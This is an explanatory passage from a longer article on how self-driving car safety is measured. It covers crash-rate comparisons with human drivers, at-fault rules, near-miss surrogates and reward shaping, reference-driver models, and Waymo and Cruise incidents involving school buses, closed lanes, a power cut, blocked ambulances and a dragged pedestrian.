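The IIHS study is valuable because Waymo has an interest in the result, but the study isn't fully independent. It uses mileage that Waymo chose to publish, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind. No other company publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison. Waymo also releases the list of crashes behind its figures, so others can repeat the calculation.

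A more fundamental criticism is that human drivers are a low standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this criticism in its headline. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and NHTSA attributes 30 percent of road deaths in 2024 to crashes involving a drunk driver. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". They consider it as legitimate to compare the car with how well people could drive as with how well they do, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. If such drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study would shrink from 68 to 37 percent.

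Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since nobody inside can get hurt. In the IIHS count, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes. That is a good defense of the size of the reduction, but it doesn't show whether robotaxis will add traffic. If the cars drive enough extra miles, many of them empty, total crashes could rise even with fewer crashes per mile.

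Results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 3 percent more in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. Neither analysis could adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. IIHS president David Harkey limits the conclusion accordingly, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

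### What the word "collision" hides

A count of collisions combines events of very different severity. Of the 6.18 million crashes that American police recorded in 2024, 72 percent damaged only property, 27 percent injured someone and 0.6 percent killed someone. Deaths fell by 4.3 percent from 2023, even though the total number of crashes rose by 0.7 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Many of Waymo's reported collisions were also minor. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mile per hour.

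The count also leaves out who got hurt. In 1996, 20 percent of Americans killed in traffic were on foot, on a bicycle or on a motorcycle. By 2024 the share was 38 percent. Changes such as heavier, taller vehicles may have shifted danger from people in cars to people outside them, or seat belts and airbags may have saved people in cars while nothing changed for anyone else. The share alone can't show that pedestrians are worse off, but it does show that a falling death toll may hide very unequal progress.

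Waymo's figures show no sign of such a shift. Its cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93, and nine that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had 65. The IIHS sample is too small to confirm this. It contains three collisions with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower than the human rate or more than three times as high.

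### At-fault rules

Many studies count only the crashes that a driver caused. This seems fairer, since a driver waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Courts and insurers decide fault from traffic law and evidence. Benchmarks use cruder rules, such as NAVSIM's exemption for collisions while the car is standing still.

Counting only the crashes a driver caused can also make past crashes a better guide to future ones. *Bus accident record* found that, with this method, correlations between drivers' crash counts in different periods rose faster with the average number of crashes, and it recommends excluding other crashes. But this leaves fewer crashes to count, which slightly lowered the correlations in *Bus driver accident record*.

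The law generally presumes that the rear driver in a rear-end crash is to blame for following too closely, which can be misleading. A car that brakes sharply for a plastic bag can cause a crash without breaking any law. In 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies, the self-driving car struck the other vehicle in only three. Yet Teoh and colleagues judged that the self-driving car was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven, including at least four in which it was the car that was hit.

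Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, while other drivers ran into them only 40 percent less often. Perhaps no amount of care can prevent distracted people from hitting a stationary car, or perhaps Waymo's cars sometimes stop where people don't expect them to. The crash counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Waymo counts every crash and doesn't publish who was at fault, because it considers fault a legal question. Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because insurers mostly pay for damage their own customers caused. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars, over 25 million miles, had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent car models.

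Counting only at-fault crashes is riskier in training than in evaluation. If the reward penalizes only crashes the car causes, it doesn't teach the car to brake for someone who runs a red light. Good drivers allow for other people's mistakes, so a penalty meant to teach this has to cover some crashes that are someone else's fault.

### Moral luck

Even a record of at-fault crashes depends partly on luck. Two drivers may look at their phones for the same three seconds on the same street, and a child may step out in front of only one of them. In Britain, careless driving normally brings a fine and penalty points, but causing a death by careless driving can bring up to five years in prison.

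Bernard Williams introduced the term *moral luck* for such cases in a 1976 symposium with Thomas Nagel. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He thought this driver would rightly feel agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel. Nagel described a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the brakes fail, he will blame himself for a death, but if no child appears, he has only a small piece of negligence to regret, although he did the same thing in both cases.

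Nagel saw a conflict between two beliefs that people find hard to give up: that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control, and that a driver who kills a child deserves more blame than an equally careless driver who kills no one. Some philosophers reply that a death is only evidence of carelessness, so if we knew that two drivers were equally careless, we should blame them equally. The Poisson example supports part of this reply, since a single crash is evidence of bad driving, though not strong evidence.

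David Lewis suggested in 1989 that the law's harsher treatment of people who do harm works like a lottery. Everyone who takes the same risk faces the same chance of the heavy punishment, so the treatment is equal before the outcome is known. A collision penalty works the same way. Suppose that once in every 10,000 times a driver looks at a phone, a child steps out and is hit, and the penalty is a million points. Two drivers who each look at a phone once have the same expected loss of 100 points, even if one loses a million and the other loses nothing.

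### When averaging helps

Judging people by their crashes can be unfair, because one unlucky afternoon may decide a person's record. Luck matters much less in training, where it largely evens out if the average includes enough drives. Suppose one policy hits a child once in 10,000 drives on average and a safer one once in 20,000. After 10,000 drives, the expected counts are 1 and 0.5, and the worse policy may easily look better. After a million drives, the expected counts are 100 and 50, and chance typically shifts them by only about 10 and 7, so the difference is clear.

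Each new version of the software also starts a new crash record. Waymo combines crashes across versions because each version alone has too few to analyse. The combined record gives a good estimate of how the fleet has performed, but a dangerous change in the latest version could take millions of miles to show up. Waymo relies on separate tests before release to catch such a change.

More driving doesn't make a crash record more revealing if the situations that would expose bad driving never occur. GIGAFLOW's long test, for example, had no road users as small as a child. More driving also doesn't help if other people prevent the crashes. If cyclists always swerve out of the way of a driver who passes too close, that driver won't hit them even in a billion miles.

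## Can near misses, hard braking and safe distances fill the gap?

An observer could measure how much room a driver leaves each cyclist, even if the driver never hits one. Researchers call this a *surrogate safety measure* because they use it to estimate crash risk without waiting for crashes, which are rare. Engineers can also include surrogates in a reward, so that a car loses points for getting into a dangerous situation even if no one is hurt.

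### Three ways to measure a near miss

*Time to collision* is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. When one car follows another,

TTC = gap / (speed of rear car − speed of front car)

A car doing 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one doing 10, has a time to collision of 20/(15 − 10) = 4 seconds. If the front car is at least as fast as the one behind, the formula predicts no collision, however small the gap. A car 10 metres behind a lorry therefore gets a perfect result when both are doing 25 metres per second.

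*Post-encroachment time* applies when two paths cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the crossing point and the second one reaching it:

PET = arrival of the second − departure of the first

If a cyclist clears the point at 10.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 11.2, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. This measure doesn't require guessing what would have happened next, but it doesn't account for the car's speed.

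*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, is a set of rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. Its safe following distance assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time ρ and only then brakes, fairly gently:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

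Here v is the rear car's speed and u the front car's, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the weakest braking it will apply, and B is the front car's strongest braking. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses ρ = 0.3 seconds and sets a, b and B to 6, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. For the car and the lorry at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is then 7.5 + 0.3 + 89.8 − 39.1 = 58.5 metres. The 10-metre gap is far too short, and even 50 metres is not enough. But if the car can be relied on to brake as hard as the lorry (b = 8), the safe distance drops to 13.6 metres, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

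Surrogates can distinguish between drives that a collision count rates equally. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 test runs in which another vehicle cut in front of a car running Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. The car hit nothing. Its driving, graded by the smallest time to collision in each run, was "ultra-conservative" in 98 runs, conservative in one, normal in six, assertive in one and aggressive in two. However, both aggressive runs started with the vehicles already slightly overlapping lengthwise, so their grade reflects the starting position at least as much as the driving.

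### Do near-crashes predict crashes?

Near misses are a good substitute for crashes only if the two are correlated. The classic evidence comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars around Washington, DC, for about a year. It recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes over roughly two million miles. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo et al., 2010) analysed these events and found a strong relationship between the frequencies of the two, and no sign that they had different causes. But relying on near-crashes underestimated how much particular risk factors contribute to crashes. One likely reason is that a near-crash usually needs somebody to react in time, which an inattentive driver often fails to do.

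The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also isn't constant. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) uses data from SHRP2, a later American study that monitored more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. A search for events in which another vehicle changed lanes or merged in front of the driver returned 685, of which three were crashes. That is over 200 near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study, so nobody can convert one count into the other without knowing what kind of event was counted.

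Olleja and colleagues then reconstructed 38 of the near-crashes in simulation and removed the driver's braking. The cars collided in 24 of them but not in the other 14, although reviewers had classed all 38 as near-crashes. The 38 are not a random sample, but the results suggest that a sizeable share of recorded near-crashes would have ended without a collision even if the driver had not braked.

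The opposite error, missing dangerous driving, is probably worse. SHRP2 found its events partly by searching the recordings for sudden movements such as harsh braking. Olleja and colleagues point out that this can miss drivers who never braked, for instance because they were distracted. The search might not find a driver who looks at a phone and passes too close to a cyclist at a steady speed.

### Penalizing risk before an impact

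Abouelazm and colleagues put surrogates directly into a reward. They argue that a penalty for collisions alone doesn't tell a car which of its earlier actions were risky. Their reward already covered progress, traffic rules, speed, lane position and comfort, and they added a risk penalty at every step. For a vehicle ahead, and considering only the distance along the lane, the formula is

penalty = [(gap / r)⁴ + 1]⁻⁴

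where r is the gap that the designer wants. The penalty is 1 at contact and 0.06 at the desired gap. One half of the total risk penalty uses a fixed r of 2 metres. The other half takes r from the RSS formula, which gives 4.7 metres for two cars travelling at 4 metres per second. At half that distance, the penalty is already 0.78.

For vehicles on crossing paths, the second half uses time to collision instead:

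penalty = −log₁₀(TTC / 7)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A predicted collision seven or more seconds away costs nothing, one 3.5 seconds away costs 0.3, and one 0.7 seconds away costs the full point. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

The researchers trained cars in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights, and tested them at three junctions that they had not seen in training. Density here is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum:

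| Traffic density | Risk penalty | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | No | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, or about two-fifths. This is given as "21%" in the paper's summary, which understates the improvement. Average speeds hardly changed, so the cars didn't avoid collisions simply by driving more slowly. But they left the road much more often, and in the densest traffic this cancelled more than half of the improvement in collisions. The penalty for leaving the road was 50 points, at least as large as for any crash, so the cars had no incentive to prefer it. They probably moved sideways to avoid the risk penalty and went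 too far. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the increase as a necessary trade-off, but that seems too generous when the cars drove off the road on one trip in eight.

All of these cars still drove poorly, and even the best collided on 19.6 percent of its trips. It's also unclear why the risk penalty helped. It may have changed which way of driving earned the most reward, or it may have given the cars more frequent feedback, so they learned faster.

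### New proxies in place of the old one

A surrogate in a reward is also a proxy, so a car can improve its score without becoming safer. For example, a car that follows two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision. Post-encroachment time can even reward speeding, because a car that would clear a crossing one second before a pedestrian arrives can raise the figure to 1.5 seconds by going faster. A long following distance is harder to fault, though on a busy motorway other drivers may move into the gap, and the car must then drop back again.

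Hard braking is the most awkward of these measures. Drivers who often brake hard may be following too closely or noticing hazards late, and counting hard stops helps to identify them. But once a hazard appears, braking hard is often the right thing to do. Suppose a reward deducts 1 point for hard braking and 100 for a crash. A ball rolls into the road, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that the car will hit a child running after it unless it brakes hard. Driving on loses 0.5 points on average and braking loses 1, so driving on scores better. With a crash penalty of 1,000 points, braking scores better, but only when the risk is above 0.1 percent.

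Tesla gave human drivers a similar incentive in 2021, when it used a Safety Score from 0 to 100 to decide who could try its Full Self-Driving Beta software. The score combined collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, unsafe following and forced Autopilot shutdowns. Tesla defined hard braking as slowing by more than 0.3 g, or about 6.7 miles per hour each second, and measured it as a percentage of all time spent braking at more than 0.1 g. In the original formula, each extra percentage point raised the predicted crash frequency by about 13 percent. An otherwise perfect driver with 2 percent hard braking scored 96, and the first owners to get the software that October needed 100.

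Because the measure was a percentage, a driver could also improve it by braking moderately when there was no need. Four seconds of hard braking in 200 seconds of braking is 2 percent, but another 200 seconds of moderate braking reduces this to 1 percent. Some owners wrote online that they had driven through amber lights to avoid a hard stop. These anecdotes fit the incentive, but they don't show how common this was or whether the same drivers would otherwise have stopped. That month, Tesla's finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, said that drivers using the score were 30 percent less likely to crash. This comparison is weak too, because careful drivers may have been keener to sign up.

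Studies of insurance *telematics*, in which a device reports on a customer's driving in return for a possible discount, provide better evidence. In a 2019 study of a US insurer's customers, Miremad Soleymanian, Charles Weinberg and Ting Zhu found that hard braking fell by 21 percent after six months. That could be because drivers left more room, or because they failed to brake when they needed to. Using insurance claims, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman estimated in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) that drivers who opted in became 30 percent safer while the insurer monitored them. So monitoring seems to improve driving overall, despite any harm from avoided braking. But the improvement may not come from scoring hard braking, as drivers may take more care simply because they know they're being watched.

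### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, 1999) describes a safe way to add surrogates if a designer wants them only to speed up learning. One of its examples of what can go wrong is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away.

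Their solution, *potential-based reward shaping*, starts by giving every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for situations that the designer considers more promising. When the car moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1, and the potential is −5 when the car is tailgating and 0 otherwise. The car loses 5 points when it closes in and gets them back when it drops away, so it can't earn anything by going round in circles. If it crashes while tailgating, the drive ends and the potential returns to 0. The car then gets its 5 points back at the moment of impact, which looks alarming, but this only cancels the earlier loss. The full collision penalty still applies.

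Over a complete drive, the gains and losses cancel except for the potential at the start, so the extra reward totals −Φ(s₁) whatever the car does and can't change which policies are best. Knox and colleagues call this property *policy invariance*. The risk penalty that Abouelazm and colleagues used doesn't have it, because a car loses points at every step it stays too close and never gets them back.

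Most driving rewards don't use the method. Knox and colleagues note that every shaping technique with such a guarantee requires the designer to write the hints separately from the true reward, and nobody has an agreed true reward for driving. Some of the rewards they surveyed gave points for keeping away from other vehicles. This could be a hint about how to avoid crashes, or something people want for its own sake, since a close pass frightens a cyclist even if there is no crash.

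The designer has to decide whether a near-miss penalty is only a training hint or part of the true reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so if the true reward counts only collisions, a policy that passes cyclists 20 centimetres away and never touches them is as good after shaping as before. Shaping can help a car learn to avoid crashes sooner, but to make near misses count, the designer has to put them in the true reward and accept that this will change how the car drives.

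### Comparison with a careful driver

A time to collision of one second may be the car's fault or the fault of someone who swerved in front of it. To allow for this, engineers simulate a careful human driver, called a *reference driver*, in the same situation and check whether that driver would have avoided the crash.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, contains two reference driver models that help to decide which crashes are preventable. Both models respond only by braking. UNECE, the UN commission behind the regulation, defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

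The first model uses fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane, the model allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The delay is the same however quickly the other car moves. After those 1.15 seconds, a 1.8-metre-wide car drifting out of a 3.5-metre lane would be about 0.1 metres over the line at a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, and 1.25 metres over at 1.5 metres per second.

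The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both vehicles will go and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and 6 when a crash is imminent.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on their 38 near-crashes. They removed each human driver's braking, let the model take over, and compared the results with what the driver had done:

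| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |

In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, which suggests that the fixed delay caused them. The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes, but in five events it braked over two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

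The test somewhat favours the humans, because every driver in a near-crash by definition avoided the crash, and the sample excluded drivers who were distracted or who steered instead of braking. Still, these were ordinary volunteers, two-thirds of them under 35, and a model of a competent and careful driver shouldn't crash where they didn't. In regulation, a reference driver that reacts late makes some preventable crashes look unavoidable, so a dangerous system might pass. If the reference driver reacts very early, a system may fail because of crashes that no careful human could have prevented.

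The UN's new regulation for fully driverless cars requires manufacturers to demonstrate their systems' safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers too will need a convincing account of what a competent human driver would do, since their cars have to meet that standard.

Waymo built a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), Waymo groups simulated conflicts by type and by who is involved, and to pass, its car has to do at least about as well as NIEON in each group. This standard is demanding in one respect, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road and NIEON never does. NIEON also gets the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right, without having to choose between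 them in advance.

In simulations based on real fatal crashes, NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75 percent, according to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, gives the number of conflicts as 16, so NIEON avoided ten crashes and Waymo's system 12. The estimates of serious injury risk are more informative because they also count crashes that became milder. NIEON reduced that risk by 84 percent and Waymo's system by 93 percent, and Waymo's system did better in all 16 conflicts.

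But NIEON covers only conflicts that someone else starts, and the comparison begins once the conflict exists. This mattered in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in the company's model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The child got up and walked to the pavement, and Waymo later reported minor injuries to NHTSA, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

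A report in the AI Incident Database says NHTSA is investigating an earlier part of the drive, to find out whether the car was cautious enough near a primary school at drop-off time. Braking equally hard over the same distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed, here about 17² − 6² = 253. By this rough calculation, the same braking from √253, or just under 16 miles per hour, would have stopped the car before it reached the child. A comparison in which both drivers start at 17 miles per hour can't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

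Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, could in principle answer this. Waymo (2026) says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver keeps predicting what the other vehicle might do, assuming that people mostly follow the rules. It sticks to its plan until enough evidence builds up that the plan will turn out badly, then looks for a new one.

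The model chooses between plans by scoring them. A plan scores higher if it keeps the desired speed, stays in lane, avoids harsh braking and steering, avoids collisions or at least makes them milder, and keeps a safe margin. This is very close to a reward function, so somebody still had to decide how much each item counts. Schumann and colleagues set the parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested the model on a third without changing them. In all three, another driver suddenly brakes, crosses into the lane, or fails to give way. None of them tests whether the model would slow down outside a school before any child appears.

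## What can be wrong with a drive in which nothing is hit?

Crash records don't show whether a driver stopped for a school bus, or slowed down outside a school before any child appeared, as a careful driver does. In the United States, a school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers behind the bus generally have to stop until the sign folds back, and so do oncoming drivers unless the road is divided.

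### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. The next month, NHTSA opened an investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which lists no crashes or injuries. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

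Waymo described the cause that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Cars waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

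So the car wasn't giving up safety to save time. Keeping out of a bus's way is considerate, and a penalty for collisions alone leaves out that kind of quality. Waymo had included it here, but the software ranked it above a more important rule.

Austin's school district counted 19 incidents in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five incidents took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

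At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update could not have prevented the Waymo car's error, because the car had correctly stopped and a person then gave it the wrong answer.

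On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

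Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is somewhat encouraging, since at least some of Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

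### Why the rule protects children

Waymo pointed out in its recall filing that the car's sensors and its ability to avoid people remained fully functional as it drove past a bus. This helps a child in plain view, but a bus hides anyone walking close in front of it. Suppose a car passes at 20 miles per hour and a child steps out 5 metres ahead. If the car starts braking after 0.3 seconds, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 2.7 + 5.0 = 7.7 metres to stop. It hits the child at about 15 miles per hour, even though it reacted faster than a human could.

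The child whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica had also been out of sight, behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA (2026). School bus laws address this danger by requiring drivers to stop. A six-year-old then doesn't have to judge the speed of traffic either, but only if nearly every driver obeys.

We can infer little about the risk from the absence of collisions so far. If none of the 19 violations that Austin first counted ended in a collision, the reasoning used for a fleet with no crashes gives an upper limit of about 15 percent per pass. The true risk is probably far lower, but 19 passes are too few to show that.

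### Closed lanes

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars also drove between cones into motorway lanes closed for roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards on the motorway. In the second case, a car would have entered an area where people might be working in order to avoid another hazard.

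Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the motorways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In a separate incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so California evidently did not wait for a collision before acting.

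### The San Francisco power cut

A stationary car rarely hits anything, but it can still do harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution from the early days of the service.

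The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. If 20 workers each answer one request a minute and 30 requests come in each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour it reaches 300, and the next car waits 15 minutes in the road.

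City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes the consequences:

- People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of these cars themselves.
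- Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.
- They also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing in March, Waymo took responsibility for the gaps in communication. It can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a large power cut, so cars don't need to send a query about each dark junction. It declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.

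Crash statistics leave out failures like this, and would handle them badly even if they included them, because they add up events that are mostly independent. When one human driver freezes at a dark junction, the next usually doesn't. But all of Waymo's cars run similar software and depend on the same remote staff, so they can all fail within an hour. Some of the robotaxis were even blocking each other, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggests that it may be hard to clear such a jam with a system that treats each car as independent.

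### Blocked ambulances

Emergency crews have had the same problem on ordinary days. On 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin killed three people and injured 15. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). A police officer had to get in and drive the car away (Axios, *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*, 2026). By then the city had received complaints about 172 incidents with Waymo cars since July 2024.

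A self-driving car blocked an ambulance but didn't significantly hinder the response, according to The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). But a delay of a few minutes can kill. When someone's heart stops and nobody attempts resuscitation, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent with every minute. If a patient died because a robotaxi blocked the road, the death would appear in hospital records but not in any count of collisions.

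In June 2026, Texas announced rules that require robotaxi companies to have a licence and a plan for emergencies (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July, the head of NHTSA said that self-driving companies had to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency wanted their solutions by the end of that month (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026).

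### Conduct after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit the woman and stopped with her underneath. Then, in the best-known failure of a robotaxi, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

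The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is usually right after a minor crash of that kind because it clears the road, but the car didn't detect that a person was underneath it. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

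A collision count records one event here, and would have recorded the same event if the car had stayed where it was. A count of only at-fault collisions might record nothing. Training in simulation often leaves out what happens after a crash too, because many designers end the drive when the car crashes. A car trained that way can't learn what to do in the seconds that follow.

People also expect honesty after a crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had not shown them the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

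### Signals, yielding and noise

Drivers tell each other what they are about to do by using indicators, slowing early or holding back at a crossing. CARLA's leaderboard does not penalize failing to indicate. A car that never signals will avoid a collision on most drives, because the people around it leave more room or brake when it turns.

Cars also have to understand signals from people. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver told to wait knows the order still applies when a van passes in front of the officer. Waymo completed an update to address this on 6 November.

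Yielding to pedestrians is harder to judge, because a pedestrian at the kerb can wait for the car to pass. In December 2024, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. The simulated cars in Tartu also often failed to stop for people waiting to cross. Nobody gets hurt if the pedestrian stays put, but the pedestrian is denied the right to cross and may have to wait for a human driver to stop.

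In the summer of 2024, people living beside a Waymo car park in San Francisco complained that the empty cars were honking at each other at four in the morning. To prevent collisions, Waymo had recently taught the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. This worked well in traffic, but the company hadn't anticipated how often they would honk in its own car parks, and it changed the software. A reward that counts only collisions would have favoured the honking if it prevented even one.

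### Timid and assertive driving

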